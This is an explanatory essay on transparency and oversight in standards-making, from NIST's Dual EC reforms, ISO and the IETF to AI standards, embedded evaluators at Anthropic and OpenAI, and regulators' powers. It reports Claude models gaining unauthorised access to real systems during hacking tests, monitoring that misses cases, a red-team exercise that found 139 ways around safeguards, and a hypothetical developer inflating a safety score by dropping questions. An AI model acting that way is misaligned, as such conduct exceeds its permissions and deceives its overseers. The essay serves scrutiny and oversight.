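The advisers told NIST to hire more cryptographers, document its work openly, hold competitions where appropriate and make sure it could reject NSA's advice. Felten added that NIST shouldn't build its standards on documents that people have to buy. He also examined the two agencies' written agreement, which in its 1989 version let either agency take a disagreement to two cabinet secretaries and blocked any action until the secretaries had settled it. Felten wrote that if this gave NSA an effective veto over NIST's standards, the veto was inappropriate. A 2010 revision had already dropped the clause.

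In its February 2015 reply, NIST reported an extra $6 million for cryptographic and related work and promised an appeals procedure limited to complaints that NIST had broken its own process. After two rounds of public comment, NIST (2016) published the final rules, which dealt with most of the gaps in the record.

| Problem with Dual EC | Rule since 2016 | What can still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
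| NSA coauthors appeared only in the acknowledgements | NIST names all authors, and any agency whose staff designed an algorithm | The names of some NSA employees, which the law keeps secret |
| Authors handled comments as they saw fit | NIST posts and answers all comments on a formal draft | Proprietary or classified details, though NIST will try to summarise any that affect the standard |
| Reasons for changes were hard to trace | NIST publishes a reason for every substantive change | Reasons that rest on restricted information |
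| Some NSA advice never reached the public record | NIST acknowledges contributions that significantly affect the text, even from its monthly meetings with NSA | Advice that NIST considers minor |

The rules call competitions "especially powerful" but "only one of several approaches", because competitions take a lot of time and money. NIST (2016) applied the new openness to the rules themselves by posting the two earlier drafts, the comments on each and summaries of those comments.

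Kelsey wrote of the reforms that "mostly they're not enough". He expected more from a change of culture at NIST, more independent expertise, a different relationship with NSA and an awareness that well-funded attackers may try to weaken standards from inside. He has a point, because an insider who offers a plausible reason for a bad constant would satisfy every rule in the table. The rules also might not have exposed Johnson's email about the origin of Q, because he sent it during work on the ANSI standard. When NIST adopts another organisation's standard, that organisation's procedures govern the comments, and NIST promises only to consider how open those procedures were.

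### Why cryptographers came back

NIST kept its position as the main source of civilian cryptographic standards. Kostyuk and Landau credit its quick and candid response, along with the goodwill it had earned by choosing the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open contest. In that contest, outsiders publicly attacked one another's designs, and NSA did not enter. NIST also expanded its staff from four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC to more than three times as many by 2019, plus several guest researchers a year, some of them paid by foreign governments.

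When NIST asked for ciphers that could resist quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries. This is good evidence that cryptographers were willing to work with NIST, but weaker evidence that they trusted it. Kostyuk and Landau found no other organisation able to do the job, and one cryptographer told them that a design NIST picks gets used all over the world. Farrell (2025) wrote in *NSA up to their old tricks* that he was amazed so many academics had accepted a NIST contest so soon after Dual EC.

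### ISO turns down two NSA ciphers

NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, in June 2013. ISO began to consider adding them to a standard in late 2014, and its experts voted to stop in April 2018. Nobody had broken either cipher. Much of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from delegates who opposed the ciphers, which is a reason for some caution about their view of NSA's motives. The ballots and written replies, however, are specific.

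Two of the ciphers' NSA designers also edited the draft standard, so they answered the objections to their own work. Another NSA delegate had worked on the standardisation of Dual EC. In the first consultation, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway opposed them. The meeting report contained no answer to whether ISO should include them at all, and the next call for comments omitted the question. When experts objected in 2016, the editors replied that the decision to include the ciphers "has already been made".

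The experts also wanted to know how the designers had chosen certain numbers. A cipher repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and analysts test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The *security margin* is the share of rounds that the best attack cannot reach. The designers claimed margins of about 30% on average and never less than 25%. But they did not publish a rationale until 2017, and it mostly cited other people's research.

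The delegates tried to reproduce the margins from it. The version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key has 68 rounds. By the designers' own figures, a basic attack could reach 37 rounds, a further effect might extend this by 50% in the worst case, and attackers could gain one more round at each end. That comes to 57.5 rounds, which leaves a margin of

(68 − 57.5) / 68 ≈ 15%

The designers then changed the 50% to 25% and said that the first figure had been a very cautious upper bound. With 25%, an attack reaches 48.25 rounds and the margin rises to 29%. The new margin agrees with the original claim, so the correction may well have been honest. But the designers didn't publish a derivation of either figure, and they refused to say whether NSA knew of unpublished attacks.

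ISO's rules let a committee treat a two-thirds majority as consensus when there is doubt, but the committee must still try to resolve the objections.

| National ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second draft, 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third draft, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

In the first of these ballots, 26 countries abstained. Many national bodies lack the experts to judge a cipher, and some approve proposals by default, so the number of votes in favour can overstate how many people checked the design. In April 2018 the working group voted eight to four to cancel the project, with four abstentions.

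The group added that its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that they had back doors. NSA's Neal Ziring, quoted on an East Carolina University page, called them good ciphers and said that the agency had analysed them for several years. *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters story on iTnews, reports that more than a dozen of the experts feared that NSA might know how to crack them. ISO could leave the ciphers out without settling who was right, because the designers had not given enough reasons for confidence in them.

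### The dispute at the IETF

ISO's committees work mostly in private. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) works on public mailing lists, and since 2025 it has had its own argument about NSA, over ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. NIST standardised ML-KEM in 2024 after its international contest. TLS connections can combine it with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how to use ML-KEM alone.

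In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) objects that the draft creates security risks and violates the working group's charter. He also briefly discusses NSA's influence on the new cryptography. Opponents of the draft argue that keeping the older method adds almost no overhead and would protect users if ML-KEM turned out to have a flaw. They also worry that buyers will treat any document the IETF publishes as a recommendation.

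Supporters of the draft answer that one method is simpler than two, and that products using ML-KEM alone already exist. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, points out that the draft is only informational, makes no recommendation and gives people who have already chosen this option a stable description of it. Salz (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, argues that ML-KEM differs from Dual EC in a key way because it came out of an open global competition. Salz had voted against adopting the draft, which gives his defence of ML-KEM's origins extra weight.

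The two sides agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Williams (2025) notes in *NSA up to their old tricks* that Bernstein doesn't allege that ML-KEM has a back door, only that it might be weak. Bernstein also has a connection to the outcome, since the older half of the most common combination uses his own Curve25519, but that doesn't make a low-overhead backup a bad idea.

The IETF takes no formal votes. Instead, the chairs of a working group judge whether there is "rough consensus". In April 2025, the chairs declared consensus to take up the draft, with 23 people in favour, six against and one undecided. Bernstein appealed to the steering group that approves IETF documents. In its reply, IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the steering group found no process failures by the directors who had handled his complaint, but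 declined to address the adoption decision directly. One of those directors then reviewed the adoption decision and agreed with the chairs.

The chairs didn't always side with the draft's supporters. IETF's *WG Last Call* (2025) records that they found no consensus in the group to publish the text as it stood. After a third round, in July 2026, they declared rough consensus. Ivezic's *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and method behind this figure, but the chairs refused to release any further analysis. Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, thinks the result was defensible but that anyone who publishes a fraction should explain it. IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited final comments until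 13 August, and by mid-September the draft was waiting for the IETF's editors to publish it.

The messages are public, so anyone can repeat part of the count by checking names and employers, but outsiders can't check which participants the chairs counted as experts or how the chairs weighed the objections. In an argument over what appears to be a related draft on digital signatures, Bernstein counted 37 supporters, including three Google employees and one NSA employee. This shows that NSA took part, which it is allowed to do, but one name among 37 is weak evidence that it controlled the result.

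### A reading list for outsiders

These cases suggest what to ask for when a new standard appears, and what to do with it:

1. Get every draft and compare each with the one before. Look for requirements that became weaker and for questions that disappeared, as the question of whether to include Simon and Speck did.
2. Find the authors, editors and their employers, including people named only in the acknowledgements. Check whether an editor also designed, or sells, something that the standard covers.
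3. Read the comments beside the answers. An answer such as "this has already been decided" doesn't deal with a security concern.
4. Look up the votes, the abstentions and the majority required. If there was no vote, find out who judged the consensus and how.
5. Use the minutes to check that the committee made the decisions that its editors later rely on.
6. For each number, look for a published reason and try to recalculate it.

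A missing document is worth asking for, but its absence is weak evidence of bad intent, because ordinary disorganization explains much of what NIST couldn't find.

### Europe's AI standards

The standards for high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its members are national standards organisations, which send experts. An outsider normally has to join a national committee to read the working drafts. The public can comment only when a draft reaches the enquiry stage. The draft on quality management reached that stage on 30 October 2025, about a year before the finished standard appeared.

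That same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the late standards. They let small groups of experts finish some drafts, and allowed a standard to be published after a successful enquiry without the usual final vote. The delays were an obvious practical reason for this, but skipping the vote also removed a stage at which national bodies could have rejected late changes.

National bodies usually sell the finished texts. In a March 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to the harmonised standards in question, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should help anyone who wants to read the AI standards without paying.

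Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. That is a reason to read the drafts closely, but it is an imperfect measure of control, because national bodies cast the formal votes, companies disagree with one another, and a consultant may have clients on either side. Still, experts settle most of the wording long before a vote, and people whose employers pay for their time can attend more meetings. To find out whether industry weakened a particular clause, an outsider has to compare drafts and see whose comments the editors accepted.

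The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is better documented. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, and close to 1,000 people and organisations took part. The public could read drafts from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and then the final text of July 2025. Comparing them shows, for example, that large-scale discrimination was among the main systemic risks in the first draft but had moved by the third to a list of risks that developers need only consider. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access. Without full records of those workshops, outsiders can't tell whose arguments led to the changes.

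### NIST and China

NIST's 2016 rules apply to its cryptography work, not its work on AI. In 2025 it started a pilot project called Zero Drafts, in which its staff gather public suggestions, write a preliminary text and pass it to a private standards organisation. Dual EC took the opposite route, from a closed ANSI group into a NIST document. Starting in the open is an improvement because anyone can keep NIST's version and compare it with the final standard. But after the handover, the private organisation's rules determine who can see the comments and the votes.

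China's standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from a February 2024 technical document that set unusually specific pass marks. A developer had to draw at least 1,000 questions from its test bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The system also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

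With a sample of 1,000 questions, a system is unlikely to pass by luck. One that answers 88% of a large question bank acceptably would reach 90% in only about 3% of random draws. But the 2024 document had each developer build its own bank, so a developer could reach 90% by writing easier questions. The document also gave no calculation to explain why the mark was 90% and not 95%. Chinese national standards do list the organisations and people who drafted them, so outsiders can start with those names.

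| Process | Drafts | People involved | Comments | How the decision was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST cryptography, since 2016 | Free | Authors and agencies named, except some NSA staff | Published with answers, with legal exceptions | NIST decides and explains substantive changes |
| ISO, for Simon and Speck | Mostly for members | Known to members | Mostly for members | Ballots of national bodies |
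| IETF | Free, in every version | Authors named, usually with employers | On public mailing lists | Chairs judge consensus and need not publish their weighting |
| JTC 21 | Open for comment at the enquiry stage | No full public list of experts | Mostly for members | Ballots of national bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Three drafts, free | Chairs and vice-chairs named | Chairs described the feedback in general terms | Chairs settled the text, then the Commission and member states assessed it |
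| NIST's Zero Drafts | Free until the handover | NIST staff, then another organisation's members | Public suggestions, then the other organisation's rules | The other organisation decides |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Draft published for comment in 2024 | Drafting organisations and people listed | Public comment period | Government standards authorities approve the text |

### The case for industry's experts

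Companies often say that they belong on these committees because they know the technology best. For AI this is largely true. Their engineers know how a model was trained, which tests have become too easy for it and which safeguards fail in use, and a committee without them could easily write a standard that is impractical or wrong. Inside expertise has improved standards in cryptography too. The NSA knew more than anyone outside the agency when it improved the tables in DES, and Felten also credits it with strengthening a widely used hash function.

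But NSA's superior knowledge was also the reason NIST deferred to it on Dual EC. Felten advised drawing on NSA's expertise without letting the agency make the decisions that affect security, and the same advice would apply equally well to AI companies. They can propose tests and limits, comment on drafts and explain what is feasible, while people who don't work for them edit the text and answer the objections. This arrangement depends on the independent staff's expertise, because an editor who can't follow a company's explanation has to take it on trust.

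## What only inside access can show

Every check so far depends on published information. Suppose a developer writes 200 safety questions, tries them on its own model and gets 160 safe answers, or 80%. It then drops 40 questions as unclear. The model had answered only ten of those safely, so it scores 150 out of 160 on the rest, or about 94%. The developer can publish a fingerprint of the remaining questions, let outsiders draw a sample and report every setting, and nothing will look wrong. Outsiders can see how dropping the 40 questions changed the score only if they have the results of the first trial.

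Outsiders also have no access to rejected drafts, unreported results or private instructions, such as the order that kept Don Johnson from discussing safer points for Dual EC. For AI, the unreported results may matter most. Li and colleagues interviewed five people, and the industry developers among them said that their own safety evaluations don't use published benchmarks. They use user logs, user feedback and *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but if it is common, outsiders are examining tests that companies don't rely on themselves.

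### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read drafts with and without redactions, saw an internal Anthropic review, sent the company written questions and interviewed employees.

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently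 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve, so their agreement in October is little evidence that later models will be low-risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful outsider would have been too reassured. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. Outsiders can't judge whether it did without seeing the examples.

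METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic had also left evidence out of the internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

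In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what changed afterwards.

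Preparing records for an outside reviewer can also turn up things a company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set the first scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

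Evaluators can also test internal systems directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, also found new weaknesses.

### Redactions

As METR has gained more access, it has also seen more that it can't publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

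METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether they affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than not knowing that anything was left out, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden material. That takes a good deal of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

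An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least judge whether a company's redactions were reasonable. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that the company had withheld from the public and assessed the redactions against four criteria. This approach also works with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and approved what METR could disclose. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

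### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 both companies began letting *embedded evaluators* work inside them. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff get company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

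A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ (see Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)).

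| Evaluator | Task | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Assess the company's risks | Narrow redactions; no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | In the first phase, only that run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Check whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | What employees say is publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
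| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Judge the scope and quality of selected alignment tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Of these tasks, Transluce's bears most directly on whether a company made its own tests too easy. Its staff will read private evaluations for problems such as deception and see the models' raw reasoning. But OpenAI selects the evaluations, approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which would show outsiders where the company didn't want it to look. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

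Apollo's rule about conversations could greatly limit what an assessor can publish about private instructions. If Johnson had told an embedded assessor about NSA's order in person, the assessor could have published it only with formal confirmation or separate proof. The rule has a fair purpose, because one employee's remark may be mistaken or incomplete. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

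Delays before publication also need watching. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix findings before they are published. Computer security researchers commonly allow this delay because describing an unrepaired flaw is dangerous. The delay makes less sense when the finding is that a test is too easy, because the company could release the model before anyone outside heard about the problem.

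OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees with the researchers, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

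### Who pays, and who counts as independent

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. METR raises its own funds and received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, while saying that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if Anthropic's billion all went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so the fee alone is unlikely to buy a favourable report. The wider relationship is more of a concern, because Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding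 tool, Claude Code, and a finding that held back a new Claude model could disrupt Accenture's own business.

Published rules on independence are still limited. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that Accenture meets only on a generous reading of "operationally". OpenAI's protocols cover disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, but makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find an evaluator. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that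 no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

An evaluator's ties to AI companies can be social as well as financial. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges says that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

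The second point is harder to answer. An evaluator that relies on a company's invitation has a reason to be gentle, and the October terms, which came a month after Gyges wrote, didn't make access a legal right. METR's record is evidence that it hasn't been gentle so far. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. But none of METR's reviews is known to have stopped a release, so nobody knows how METR or the company would behave if one seemed likely to.

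Outsiders can also mistake access for approval. A company could truthfully advertise that METR agreed its risk was low without giving METR's reasons. METR has said in the past that it doesn't claim to audit companies or hold official oversight over them, and Transluce warns that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. An evaluator's presence inside a company is therefore no evidence that a test is sound. Outsiders need the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for it and the statement on redactions.

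### Employees who speak up

Employees can report what evaluators never see and benchmark scores can't show, such as how rushed the testing was. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, a Washington Post story from July 2024, cited people familiar with the testing of GPT-4o who said the company had squeezed its safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

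California's SB 53 now protects some of these people. It bars large developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

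The act protects an employee who objects to an easy pass mark only if they can show a substantial danger, because a company doesn't break the act by following such a mark. An employee has a stronger case if the company hid bad results, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's special protections don't cover telling a journalist. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, without names, so outsiders will learn little about individual cases. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees there have only the state's general whistleblower law.

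The EU's rules are broader. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, and the protection took effect in August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it can cover public disclosure if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

### Officials who can demand records

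Regulators can demand information that companies haven't offered. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a CBS News story from October 2026, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed demands to both companies in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, an Axios story, reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

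The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. This lets it compare what a company told the public with what the company's staff knew, but not decide how hard a safety test should be. A dropped set of questions or an unreported result would be relevant if it made a public safety claim misleading. The demands are not evidence that either company deceived anyone. The public may wait a long time for details, because US law exempts documents obtained this way from freedom-of-information requests. The documents usually emerge only if the agency sues or settles.

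The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let it demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, and it can use outside experts for the evaluation. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026, but it too must protect trade secrets.

### Public records, and a study that never appeared

Much of the Dual EC story came out through freedom-of-information laws, which apply to governments. These laws cover NIST and its AI testing centre, CAISI, in the United States, and the AI Security Institute, part of a government department, in Britain. EU rules on access to documents cover the Commission's AI Office. None of these laws covers Anthropic, OpenAI, METR or MLCommons, so outsiders can use them to get those organisations' records only if an agency holds a copy.

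Even then, the agency may refuse. The US law exempts confidential business information and internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations often covers drafts, which are what someone investigating a weakened standard would want. California's SB 53 goes further and exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and companies' summaries of internal-use risks from the state's public records law.

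Governments sometimes withhold their own safety results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise organised by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, says they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama, which gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also tested NIST's own framework for generative AI risks, and some of its categories reportedly proved too vague to use, which anyone relying on the framework would have wanted to know.

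NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected the reason was opposition to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST staff member said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

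These explanations come from unnamed people, and no published document confirms any of them. The former employee's remark suggests that the obstacles predated the change of government. The case for publishing the report is the same whatever the motive. In July 2025 the administration's own AI plan called for the same kind of testing. Whoever was in office, developers and users of the systems could have learned from the 139 methods, or at least from a summary of them.

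## Telling deliberate weakening from error, ageing and self-interest

Outsiders who find that a test is too easy rarely find out why. Even several suspicious facts, such as missing minutes or an unexplained number, could result from carelessness as easily as from sabotage. Some facts distinguish the two much better than others.

### What one sign is worth

A suspicious fact is evidence of deliberate weakening only if it turns up more often when someone has deliberately weakened a standard than when nobody has. Statisticians call the ratio of those two frequencies the *likelihood ratio*. If meeting minutes are missing for 80% of deliberately weakened standards and 20% of other standards, the ratio is 4. If they were missing for 80% of both, the ratio would be 1 and the missing minutes would not be evidence of deliberate weakening.

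The calculation starts from a *prior*, the chance of deliberate weakening before anyone looks at the evidence. All the numbers here are invented. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Missing minutes multiply the odds by 4, which makes them 4 to 19, a chance of 4 in 23 or about 17%. Suppose the committee also ignored outside objections, and that this is three times as likely under deliberate weakening as otherwise and unrelated to the missing minutes. The odds become 12 to 19, a chance of about 39%.

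Counting cases gives the same answers. Imagine 1,000 standards, of which someone weakened 50.

| Standards that show | Weakened | Honest | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (all 1,000) | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Missing minutes | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Missing minutes and ignored objections, with separate causes | 24 | 38 | 39% |
| Missing minutes and ignored objections, when understaffing causes both in honest committees | 24 | 190 | 11% |

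The last row covers the case where one cause explains both signs. An understaffed committee may both lose its minutes and ignore objections. If so, the 190 honest committees without minutes are the same 190 that ignored objections, and the chance of weakening is 24 in 214. That is lower than with missing minutes alone, because all the understaffed committees ignored objections but only 24 of the 40 saboteurs did. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly have given 39%.

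NIST's poor records, loose management and reliance on NSA's mathematics in the Dual EC case could all have come from having too few cryptographers, so together they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. A staff shortage doesn't explain why NSA forbade Don Johnson to discuss safer elliptic-curve points.

The prior, meaning the probability of sabotage before considering the signs, matters as much as the signs themselves. With a prior of 1%, the two independent signs raise the probability of sabotage to 11%, while with a prior of 20% they raise it to 75%. Nobody has measured how often people sabotage standards, so anyone who publishes such a calculation should state the prior and the reasons for it. For instance, after the leaks about NSA's programme for influencing standards, a higher prior was reasonable for a standard from NSA than for a university's benchmark.

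### How often honest tests look bad

Outsiders seldom know how saboteurs behave, but they can still work out the maximum strength of a sign as evidence of deliberate weakening. At most, the sign appears in every weakened test, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its frequency among honest tests. The studies of AI benchmarks described earlier give rough estimates of that frequency, assuming most benchmarks are honest.

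| Sign | How often it appears | Highest possible ratio | Highest chance of weakening, from a prior of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major flaw that an automated auditor can exploit | 10 of 10 agent benchmarks | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| A result published without the basic settings needed to repeat it | 96.5% of records | 1.04 | 5.2% |
| No updates since publication | 4 of 5 benchmark makers interviewed | 1.25 | 6.2% |
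| Results given mainly as a pass-or-fail rate | 79% of 210 safety benchmarks | 1.27 | 6.2% |
| No statement of which risks the test leaves out | 66% of the same 210 | 1.5 | 7.4% |

None of these signs can change a 5% suspicion of deliberate weakening by much. For example, the flaw in the coding test SWE-bench Verified is very weak evidence that its makers weakened it on purpose, because every other benchmark the auditor tried also had a flaw.

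The figure on updates comes from Li and colleagues, who did their interviews between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one of the five makers regularly updated his benchmark. The other four hadn't changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because they saw little incentive or the work cost too much. One had meant to keep improving his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. The maker who worked on mental health needed new data, which was hard to get.

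The percentage is unreliable because it comes from five people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If only half of honest makers neglected their benchmarks, neglect would be at most twice as likely among dishonest makers, and seeing it would raise a 5% suspicion to at most 9.5%.

Three of the five described saturation as a common reason for abandoning a benchmark. The one who updates his benchmark gives each dataset an estimated expiry date, because he expects any prompt to end up in developers' training data as soon as he publishes it. These are impressions, not measured rates, but outsiders can check whether a particular test has aged by looking up its early scores. If the leading systems failed when the test was new and pass now, as happened with SuperGLUE, ageing is enough to explain why the test is easy.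 If they passed in the first week, ageing doesn't explain it, and error, self-interest and sabotage remain possible.

The interviews also contain some support for self-interest as an explanation. The same maker thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". That is one insider's general opinion, and it doesn't identify any test that a company made easy.

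### DES and its two unexplained changes

NSA helped shape two unexplained features of DES. The lookup tables turned out to protect users, but the short key left them vulnerable.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables, called *S-boxes*, replace six bits with four. Many people suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trapdoor. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables at IBM, published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team already knew in 1974 about an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*.

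In this attack, someone chooses many pairs of messages with the same difference between the two messages in each pair, has them encrypted, and follows how that difference changes from round to round. If the tables usually turn a given input difference into the same output difference, the attacker can predict the pattern through the whole cipher and work out the key.

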